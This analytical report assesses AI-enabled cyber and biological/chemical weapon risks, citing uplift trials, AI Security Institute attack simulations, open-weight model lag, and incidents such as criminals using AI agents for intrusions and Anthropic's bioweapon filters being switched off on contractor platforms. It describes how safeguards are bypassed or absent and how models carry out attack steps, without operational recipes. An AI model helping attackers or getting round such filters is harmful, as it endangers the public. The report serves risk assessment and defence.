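Evidence from AI companies has other weaknesses. Anthropic can't see what the people misusing its models do with rival models, and it often can't confirm what they tell it. For instance, the claim that one group could remotely control car chargers in people's homes comes from the criminals themselves. When Anthropic judges that a campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, it relies on its investigators' experience, without the comparison group that an uplift trial would have. The company also sells closed models, and reporting that its own monitoring caught dangerous hackers is good publicity for it. But these reports also reveal that its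 models were misused, and a company that cared only about its image might have published nothing.

The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who used AI against an estimated 62 organisations. (Ransomware locks up an organisation's computers until it pays.) This outside evidence, which came from the attackers' own exposed systems, shows much the same division of labour, with AI carrying out the steps and people approving them.

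### How much of an attack AI now carries out

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminals and state-backed hackers were using AI. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the report concluded that AI helped most with scaling up the preparation for attacks and was not yet carrying out attacks fully autonomously. Seven months later, Anthropic reported that AI had directly executed or coordinated most of the operations it described.

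The change is real but smaller than these two findings suggest. Anthropic was describing its most striking cases, some of which began before February, while the February report was assessing the whole field. In November 2025, Anthropic had already disrupted an espionage campaign in which AI ran large parts of the operation without human intervention and broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. In 2026, more kinds of attackers became able to do this. By September, Anthropic had found every class of attacker it investigated using AI this way, including lone individuals.

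Tests on simulated networks give a clearer measure of what AI can do alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds practice networks on which a model must plan and complete an attack from start to finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes one such exercise, which had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. These networks had no defenders watching for intruders, so success on them overstates what a model would achieve against a well-protected company. AISI has since built three networks with stronger security. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that two leading models performed about equally well on them and that neither completed the hardest.

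AI can now attack some simulated networks without help, but in the known real cases people still choose targets and review results. That human role may not limit the damage much, since a criminal would want to choose the victim and collect the money anyway. The number of victims one criminal can handle, which has already risen, matters far more than whether AI ever does the whole job.

### Losses so far

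In the largest recent theft, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, blames North Koreans and expects AI to make such crimes worse soon. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), Binance named internal AI tools among the things that helped the thieves reach its engineers. This does not show that the theft would have failed without AI.

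NotPetya, in 2017, was probably the costliest cyberattack before modern AI. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

| | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in California's and New York's laws | over $1 billion | more than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Binance theft, 2026 | $6.3 billion | no deaths reported |
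| NotPetya, 2017 | about $10 billion | no deaths confirmed |
| Threshold in the Delphi survey of experts | over $100 billion | more than a million dead |

Both attacks were several times larger than the states' financial threshold. Another attack on that scale would meet the financial test for catastrophe under either law if AI contributed materially to it. The experts' threshold is ten times the damage from NotPetya and about sixteen times the Binance theft. No single attack has reached it so far, but one conceivably could by crippling software that much of the world uses.

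These sums also mix different kinds of loss. A theft moves money from its owner to a thief, whereas NotPetya stopped ports and factories from working. Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, within days of the theft, though not necessarily by getting the money back from the thieves. Customers could therefore recover from a loss of billions far more easily than a region could recover from months without electricity.

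Deaths are harder to count because cyberattacks usually kill indirectly. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. That is close to the states' threshold of 50, but the deaths were spread over six years and many separate attacks. A catastrophe that killed a million people would be about 15,000 times larger than the upper estimate.

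### Could an attack on infrastructure kill many people?

In October 2026, so many serious security flaws and break-ins came to light that some specialists called the month "Black October". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*, describe growing worries that hackers with AI could disable large parts of the internet. The fear is reasonable in one respect: many organisations depend on the same software, so a single flaw can give attackers a way into thousands of unrelated organisations at once. For example, researchers using AI found two flaws, about ten years old, in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites.

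To cause mass deaths, attackers would have to disable essential services for a long time. Hospitals have generators and water companies have reserves, so a power cut of a few hours kills few people. In 2015, hackers cut the electricity to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. An outage of several weeks across a whole region would be much more dangerous, because generators would run out of fuel, pumps would stop and pharmacies couldn't restock.

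AI could make long outages more likely by increasing the number of simultaneous attacks. Suppose a country's specialists can restore ten crippled hospitals a week. If attackers disable twenty a week, the backlog grows by ten every week, and patients are turned away from hospitals that would have recovered quickly from an isolated attack. Since one person with AI can already steal data from dozens of companies at once, this seems the most plausible way for ordinary hacking to become deadly on a large scale. But shutting down dozens of hospitals is a different task, and nobody has published evidence of AI being used to do it.

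Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, has argued that the harm will stay bounded. Early in October, Lambert claimed that if Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, had leaked to the public that spring, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden jump in danger. By contrast, the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. After the events of October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mostly stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

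Lambert reasons in part that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The attacker also has to reach a victim whose system has the flaw, get past other protections and then do something harmful with the access. Lambert also thinks people are good at coping and fixing urgent problems. At the time, the disruption had mostly affected companies running large digital products, and public infrastructure had kept working.

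Attackers' motives are another reason for optimism. Criminals want living victims who can pay, and spies usually want to stay hidden. The cyber cases that Anthropic described fit this pattern, as they are mostly theft, extortion and espionage. A group that shut down a country's power grid would earn little from it, and police forces and several armies would be looking for the group.

Attackers have less reason for restraint in wartime, when a state may want its enemy's power stations to fail. An attack can also do far more damage than intended, as NotPetya did. And AI could help the small number of people who want destruction for its own sake but have never had the skills. Nobody knows how many there are. If there are very few, or if they would fail at some later step, easier hacking will mainly produce more theft. If there are many, the past record is a poor guide to future attacks, because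 the people able to attack infrastructure mostly worked for governments that had reasons to hold back.

On present evidence, Lambert's side has the stronger argument about mass deaths. Decades of hacking have caused huge financial losses but few known deaths, and AI has so far mostly made the same crimes faster. The argument is weaker for economic damage, because some attacks have already cost billions and shared software could multiply the losses. It also depends on defenders being able to keep repairing systems about as quickly as attackers break them.

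### Attackers, defenders and the time to repair

In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). AI can also help defenders, because the same model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find it for the software's owner. For example, researchers used AI to find the PHP flaws, which had gone unnoticed for about a decade, and could then start work on a repair.

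But a repair doesn't protect a system until its owner installs it. In *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026), the computer scientist Junfeng Yang explains that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit, while the defenders' work has not sped up. Owners have to test a repair before installing it, and some take much longer than others. The US cybersecurity agency had seen no attacks using the PHP flaws, but within five days it listed them as actively exploited. It gave civilian federal agencies three days, until 29 October, to fix their systems.

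For a flaw that becomes public when its repair does, the danger can be written as

exposure = time until owners install the repair − time until attackers can use the flaw

with exposure at zero if the owners finish first. In an invented example, attackers need 30 days to work out how to use a flaw and a company installs the repair in 20, so it is never exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the company is exposed for 18. If AI also helps the company install repairs within 5 days, exposure falls to 3. Attackers gain more at first because they can use a new tool immediately, without asking anyone whether it might interrupt the payroll.

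Attackers' costs are already falling. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, lists a finding that a freely downloadable model could produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic likewise argues that the Russian group's automated methods have, "at least in theory", shifted costs onto defenders.

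Yang thinks the attackers' advantage could be temporary, because AI may eventually install repairs automatically without interrupting a website. The threat may also ease somewhat because much of the recent surge in discoveries consists of old flaws that nobody had looked hard enough to find, and attackers can't use them once owners have repaired them. New software brings new flaws, but its makers can check it with AI before releasing it. Lambert expects the rise in discoveries to level off, though only after a long time.

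That should help a large software company more than a small hospital or water supplier. Small hospitals and water suppliers often have few technical staff and equipment that can't easily be switched off for an update, so they may stay exposed long after browsers and banks are safer. They are also where an outage is most likely to kill someone. Fraud has no equivalent of a permanent repair. Banks can delay suspicious payments, but a person who has learned to spot one kind of scam may still fall for the next.

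### What a lag of a few months allows

AI companies can make hacking harder by checking who uses their models, blocking dangerous requests and banning offenders. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and says their safeguards greatly reduce the help they give attackers. But nobody can enforce such controls on an open-weight model, so controls on closed models can restrict access to a given level of hacking skill only until an open-weight model reaches it.

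Open-weight models take about half a year to catch up with the best closed models on cyber tasks. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months, as Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI ran its own tests, while Epoch AI combined results from many benchmarks, and they looked at different models, so the two estimates don't show that the lag grew over the summer. In December, AISI judged that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot made public in November, had matched Claude Mythos 5, a model from June.

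A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in skill if closed models have just improved sharply. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber ability. When the British and American governments' AI institutes tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, it led the open-weight models but trailed the best American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

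Moonshot tried to limit the danger from K3.1 Pro before releasing it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the scores were:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
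| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and a user can't undo it just by switching off a filter. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. General programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove, probably accounts for much of the rest.

In InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, Moonshot says it wants to avoid publishing weights that extend the absolute limit of cyber capability. By its own measure it succeeded, since an open model from its rival DeepSeek had already scored 85.7% on the same test. If every developer followed this rule, each could release a model slightly weaker than the best one available, and the overall level of capability would rise only when somebody broke the rule. The rule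 doesn't reduce the capability that open models already have.

AISI's December tests used Moonshot's released model after the removal, and it refused none of the tasks. Each successful attack on a simulated network cost about $42, according to the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. That running cost would deter hardly anyone who had a use for the model.

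Lambert treated GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the equal of Mythos and took the quiet weeks after its release as evidence that the warnings were wrong. But Epoch AI's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 was closer to the models that came just before Mythos. AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, and its weights have been public only since early November. A month without disaster is weak evidence either way, especially since criminals need time to adopt a new tool and investigators need longer to discover that criminals are using it.

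Access controls are still worth having because they give defenders some months when only they can fully use the best models. AISI describes the lag as a window for preparation. A software company can use that time to find and fix the flaws that a later open model would have found. But six months is too short for a hospital that takes a year to install a fix.

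## How much does AI help someone who wants a known biological or chemical weapon?

Hacking and fraud can be done almost entirely from a keyboard, but making a biological or chemical weapon also takes materials, equipment and physical work. Known weapons are types that people have made before, though only a few have managed it, and the danger is that AI might let many more people make them. AI already helps beginners a great deal with written questions about biology. It helped them much less in the largest public laboratory trial, but that trial used models from mid-2025, which are far behind today's.

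### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial that the research group ran in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked with a harmless virus on tasks that together stand in for making a virus. Each participant had 156 hours and a fully equipped laboratory, but had to work out which methods and equipment to use. Active Site randomly chose 77 of them to have AI models as well as the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so refusals can't explain much of the result.

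In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

The trial gives no sign that AI helped people finish, but only nine people finished, so it is also weak evidence that AI didn't help. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data would therefore fit AI cutting a beginner's chance of finishing to about a quarter, or multiplying it by more than two and a half. In percentage points, a standard method for small samples gives a range from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. The trial rules out the idea that mid-2025 AI let most beginners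 do this work in eight weeks, but AI could still have doubled a small chance of success.

A modest benefit on each task could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose a beginner has a 40% chance of completing each of three tasks. The chance of completing all three is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

If AI raises each chance to 50%, the overall chance becomes 12.5%, almost twice as high. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, about four times as many as in Active Site's trial.

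The results hint at such a benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. Active Site also tracked 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group got that far. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. (The earlier range, for finishing all three core tasks, ends at the same number by coincidence.) The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

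Five beginners without AI finished the core tasks using only the internet, in a laboratory that someone else had stocked. One of the researchers, writing for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, says experts had disagreed a lot about what beginners could do, and that the trial gives later studies a baseline. But the trial didn't test whether someone could obtain the equipment, plan an attack or avoid the police.

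### Written questions and written plans

AI makes a much bigger difference to work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), most of them from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve this way. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had attempted four of the sets, and beginners with AI beat them on three.

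A large relative gain can still leave accuracy low if it started low. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study, puts beginners' accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Even with AI, they got most answers wrong, which matters if one wrong answer can ruin months of work.

Planning trials come a little closer to what an attacker would do. In a 2025 trial of its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The score measures how much of the marking scheme a plan satisfied, so a high-scoring plan can still fail because of one serious mistake. In an earlier Anthropic trial with a weaker model, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

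In the largest planning trial, AI helped less. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested a pre-release model at Amazon with 527 non-experts. Most had taken at least one relevant university course but had no degree in the subject. One group planned with the model from the start, another used only a search engine, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

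Gupta and colleagues called uplift "material" only if some measure showed a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of its scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Biological and chemical plans did not meet this standard. The trial did find material uplift for radiological weapons, so it could detect an effect. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. The standard is strict, since a model that helped people write a first plan but not revise one would not meet it.

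The chemical results were more worrying than the biological ones. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans written with AI, compared with 19% of the biological plans. They put the average chance of causing at least 100 casualties at 11% for the chemical plans and 2.6% for the biological ones. Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the percentages are expert guesses.

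Reflection, another AI company, published a smaller trial in November. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference between beginners who planned with its new model, Beam, and beginners who planned with Moonshot's Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. That doesn't follow, because the trial compared the models only with each other and could find no difference even if both were much better than a search engine.

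| Trial | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site, 2025 | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Written plans | 63% with AI, 25% without |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Written plans | No material uplift for biological or chemical weapons |
| Reflection, 2026 | Written plans | No significant difference between two AI models |

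A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), finds the same broad pattern, in which AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Results from the planning trials fall in between and don't agree with each other. The trials used different models, marking schemes and standards for what counts as uplift, so it's hard to know how much of the disagreement, if any, comes from AI itself.

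### Why good answers didn't become finished work

The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and can't easily learn from text. Participants in the Active Site trial seem to have noticed this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

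But some of the failures had nothing to do with clumsy hands. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at one part of the work that began with decisions people could make entirely on a computer. The original trial had counted 56 participants as getting the decision it tracked right. Since only 12 of them then succeeded in the laboratory, the success rate for the physical work looked like

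12 ÷ 56 = 21%

The notebooks showed that many of those 56 had in fact gone ahead with a wrong choice, often after bad advice from the AI. Only 29 people had made all the necessary decisions correctly by their last attempt, so the success rate for the physical work could have been as high as

12 ÷ 29 = 41%

The true figure for an average beginner is probably lower than 41%, because the people who noticed the AI's mistakes may also have been better at laboratory work, and correct answers wouldn't make everyone else as careful. Still, bad advice was clearly a larger part of the problem than the first analysis suggested. Developers can fix bad advice by building better models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

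Beginners also fail to get all the help the models could give. In the computer-based study, the models did better alone than the beginners using them. In the laboratory trial, according to METR, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model diagnose what had gone wrong. A written test of the model involves no inexperienced user, so it measures what the model could contribute to someone who knew exactly what to ask.

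Some biologists think tacit knowledge was never much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complicated chemical work alone to build a bomb.

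This is a good reason not to rely on inexperience for protection, but it's a single case, chosen because the man succeeded, and making explosives differs from growing a virus. It also happened without AI. If determined people can already teach themselves the practical work, more of them can succeed without AI than the usual account assumes. AI would then help most if those people lacked reliable information, which AI supplies, and least if they could already find it online.

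### Old models and unusual people

The laboratory trial tested models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Companies released four new leading models during the trial. Active Site needed a team of four for more than a year to run it, while a company usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The METR post therefore proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests in between.

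A repeat with current models would probably find more uplift. One reason is the corrected mistakes. Another is that recent progress is concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are the most relevant to real risks, according to *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Many of the older written tests are no longer informative because they are too easy for current models.

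How much uplift has increased is a separate question, and high test scores have misled people about it before. By early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, yet in a trial a few months later, models of that generation barely helped beginners finish their tasks. METR reports that the result surprised most experts and skilled forecasters, and that several of them lowered their estimates of the current risk. The trial is a reason to distrust predictions based only on tests, although it provides little direct evidence about the models of late 2026.

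Attackers also differ from volunteers. Active Site's participants were mostly students working legally in a well-stocked laboratory, and they could stop at any time. An attacker would have to obtain everything in secret, perhaps without help, and would probably fear getting caught. But a fanatic might keep going for years, while the volunteers had eight weeks.

An average over volunteers can hide a large effect on the few who most resemble real attackers. Suppose one beginner in a hundred is persistent and talented enough that AI raises their chance of success from 10% to 60%, while AI does nothing for the other ninety-nine. The average success rate would rise by only half a percentage point, and a group of 77 might not include even one such person. If the few people who attempt an attack tend to be like that one, AI would make them six times as likely to succeed, and the trial could still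 find no effect.

Training may matter as well as persistence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more than complete beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site looked for this difference and didn't find it, but it could check only one task, and few of its participants had much experience. The users whom Anthropic blocked over possible weapons work were scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Trials with beginners provide very little evidence about how much AI would help such users.

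### From a trial to a yearly risk

To turn a trial result into a yearly risk, an analyst has to estimate the other parts of the earlier formula for added harm: the number of attempts, the chance of succeeding at the other steps, and the harm from each success.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research institute GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), considers a scenario in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who could make certain fairly complex pathogens, and also helps them plan an attack. GovAI estimates that the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. That would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage.

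Expected deaths are an average over years that would look nothing like each other. In most years nobody would die. Dividing the 12,000 deaths by the increase in probability gives the size of the epidemic that GovAI must have had in mind:

12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths

The yearly probability is roughly the number of attempts in a year times the chance that each causes an epidemic. There are many ways to arrive at GovAI's totals. Here is one, with an invented number of attempts:

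| | Attempts per year | Chance that each succeeds | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI's help | 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| AI makes success more likely | 0.5 | 2% | 1.0% |
| AI also doubles the number of attempts | 1 | 2% | 2.0% |

Uplift trials inform only part of the middle column, since a successful attack takes more than laboratory work. They don't show how many people would try. If there were one attempt every twenty years instead of every two, all of these risks would be ten times smaller. People who have never considered a biological attack because it seemed impossible might also start to consider one, and a trial with volunteers can't measure that.

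GovAI's scenario also assumes a rise of 10 percentage points, more than the trial by Active Site found. The trial's range stops at about 7, and its virus was probably easier to make than the pathogens GovAI had in mind. Active Site's participants had only eight weeks, though, and many were not graduates. Mid-2025 models do not seem to have brought about GovAI's scenario, but whether current models have is unknown. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed GovAI's work gave similar median estimates, but all were very uncertain.

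The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the median expert's estimate as 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems.

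These estimates are close to GovAI's, and AI multiplies the risk by about five in one and nearly seven in the other. The agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the estimates are about different events (an epidemic that "humans cause" might start with a laboratory accident) and many of the people who make such forecasts have read the same research. The increase to 1.5% is also difficult to apply now. o3's results suggest that AI had probably come close to the virology condition by 2025, but the experts presumably chose 1.5% because they expected a model with such scores to be a great help in a laboratory, and the Active Site trial later cast doubt on that. The present risk from such epidemics could reasonably be between the two estimates or outside them.

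### The historical record

No terrorist group or lone attacker is known to have caused an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. The best-known attempts did far less damage. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, had a biological weapons programme led by people with graduate degrees, but it failed. The cult killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 2001, letters containing a biological agent killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them.

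This record is too short to settle the argument over small yearly risks. If the risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic were 0.15% a year, the chance of seeing none in fifty years would be

(1 − 0.0015)⁵⁰ ≈ 93%

If the risk were 1.0% a year, the chance of fifty quiet years would still be about 61%, so fifty quiet years favor the low figure only slightly over the high one. They are strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year before AI, which would have made the chance of fifty quiet years about 0.5%.

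The failures can also be interpreted in more than one way. Aum Shinrikyo had money and educated members, so its failure suggests that knowledge is only a small part of what an attacker needs. But perhaps its scientists kept making mistakes that a good adviser would have caught. In that case AI might have helped them a great deal, and the long run of failed attempts would be weak evidence about future ones.

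Chemical weapons need separate treatment because they don't spread from person to person, so forecasts of epidemics don't cover them. A chemical attack can kill many people, but it could hardly kill a million. The Tokyo attack injured enough people to meet the threshold for catastrophe in the Californian and New York laws. Amazon's results suggest that a beginner with AI is closer to a usable chemical plan than to a biological one. The case for concern about chemical weapons therefore rests more on how likely an attack is than on how large it could be.

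### What Anthropic's threshold means

Anthropic divides its concerns about chemical and biological weapons into two levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy.

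Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which a cautious company might do without being sure. According to *CB Threat Models*, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had probably already crossed the CB-1 threshold.

The laboratory trial doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it tested much older models and Anthropic also relies on planning trials and experts' impressions, where AI does better. "Significantly help" also has no numerical threshold, so a model that doubled a beginner's chance of success from 5% to 10% might count as a significant help to one reader and not to another. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, isn't very worried by a multiple like 1.42 and cares mostly about whether AI lets people do things they could not realistically have done before. That is a sensible test, although when the chance of success starts very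 low, a multiplied chance can be difficult to distinguish from a new ability.

An attack can remain unlikely even after a model reaches the threshold. In its risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as low, according to an article carried by Webull. It also rated the risk from novel ones as low, but with more uncertainty. Zvi finds "low" reasonable for now, mainly because very few people want to carry out such an attack and those who do face many obstacles. The rating also depends on the assumption that safeguards stop most misuse. Anthropic runs filters on its models that are meant to block help with biological weapons, and a determined attacker would have to get past them or use an open-weight model.

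The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious conversations. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, but many of those firms could not have kept out even a would-be attacker with basic training.

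Anthropic later had one of its models search every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which testers were trying to get harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clear misuse. The search would have missed anything the model failed to recognise as dangerous, but Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

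In August the company still raised its estimate of the February risk from "very low" to "low". Its original assessment had not considered the contractor platforms. It also now thinks it more likely that it has other unknown gaps of this kind. According to The Next Web, no rival has published a comparable account of its safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether other companies have had the same problem.

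## How credible is AI help with weapons worse than any that exist?

New kinds of biological or chemical weapons could kill far more people than known ones, but there is much less evidence about them. The main fear is that AI could help a state or a well-funded team of scientists create something much worse than COVID-19, which killed at least seven million people. Anthropic's tests suggest that its best models can already make expert teams faster and more likely to succeed. The tests do not show that AI can replace the rare specialists such a project would need, and nobody knows how many teams would try.

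### A danger that is hard to test

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a scenario in which a group with moderate resources, such as a team with expert backing, makes and uses a novel weapon. AI would help as a team of world-class experts might, by suggesting ideas and helping to improve designs. A catastrophe would require someone with enough resources to attempt such a weapon, succeed, and then release it, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

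Anthropic calls this threat model "inherently uncertain". Nobody knows what the weapon would be like, and in February the company had not yet worked out which kinds of AI help would matter most. The usual tests are also hard to connect to the danger, because testers can compare a model's advice with what is known to work only when the weapon is already known. Finding out whether a novel design works would mean making the weapon.

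Anthropic did attach numbers to the steps in its August risk report. According to Zvi, it gave each potential attacker a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5–20% chance of release within a decade. Multiplying the lowest figures, and then the highest, gives the risk from one attacker:

1% × 1% × 5% = 1 in 200,000

10% × 10% × 20% = 1 in 500

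The overall estimates Zvi quotes range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are ten times the figures for one attacker, which would fit a world with ten attackers.

Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, though it finds human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible. If that means 70 million deaths, expected deaths range from 350 to 140,000 a year, depending on the estimate. GovAI estimates that lone attackers helped by AI would cause 12,000 extra deaths a year, which is well within that range, so these numbers don't show whether novel weapons are the larger danger.

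Zvi thinks even the top of the range may be too low. Anthropic cites evidence that some states have secret weapons programmes, which seems to make a 1–10% chance of an attempt too low. But a state can run a weapons programme without trying to make something worse than COVID-19, so the low figure is easier to defend than Zvi allows. Zvi's objection to the last step is stronger, because dangerous materials have escaped from laboratories before. Zvi also points out that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps, which is the question in dispute.

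### Why the vaguer danger got the higher rating

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. The higher rating for novel weapons looks backwards, because the company considered them much harder to make and judged that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not provide the help that either well-resourced groups or beginners would need.

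Safeguards probably explain much of the difference, because the ratings describe the risk that remains after Anthropic's precautions. Anthropic had filters against known weapons, checked users who wanted exemptions, and paid people who found ways past the filters. Its main precaution against novel weapons was monitoring what its models could do. It had not extended the filters to all the relevant research because that could also block valuable work in medicine and biology. The low rating for novel weapons therefore depended on the model not being good enough to help.

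Uncertainty can raise a rating too. Suppose one analyst is sure that the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000. Another thinks it is probably 1 in 100,000 but sees a one-in-ten possibility that it is really 1 in 100. The second analyst's best guess is lower, yet the average is

(0.9 × 0.00001) + (0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000, ten times the first analyst's figure. A company that can't rule out the bad case has a good reason not to call the risk "very low".

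The two ratings have since moved closer together:

| Assessment | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
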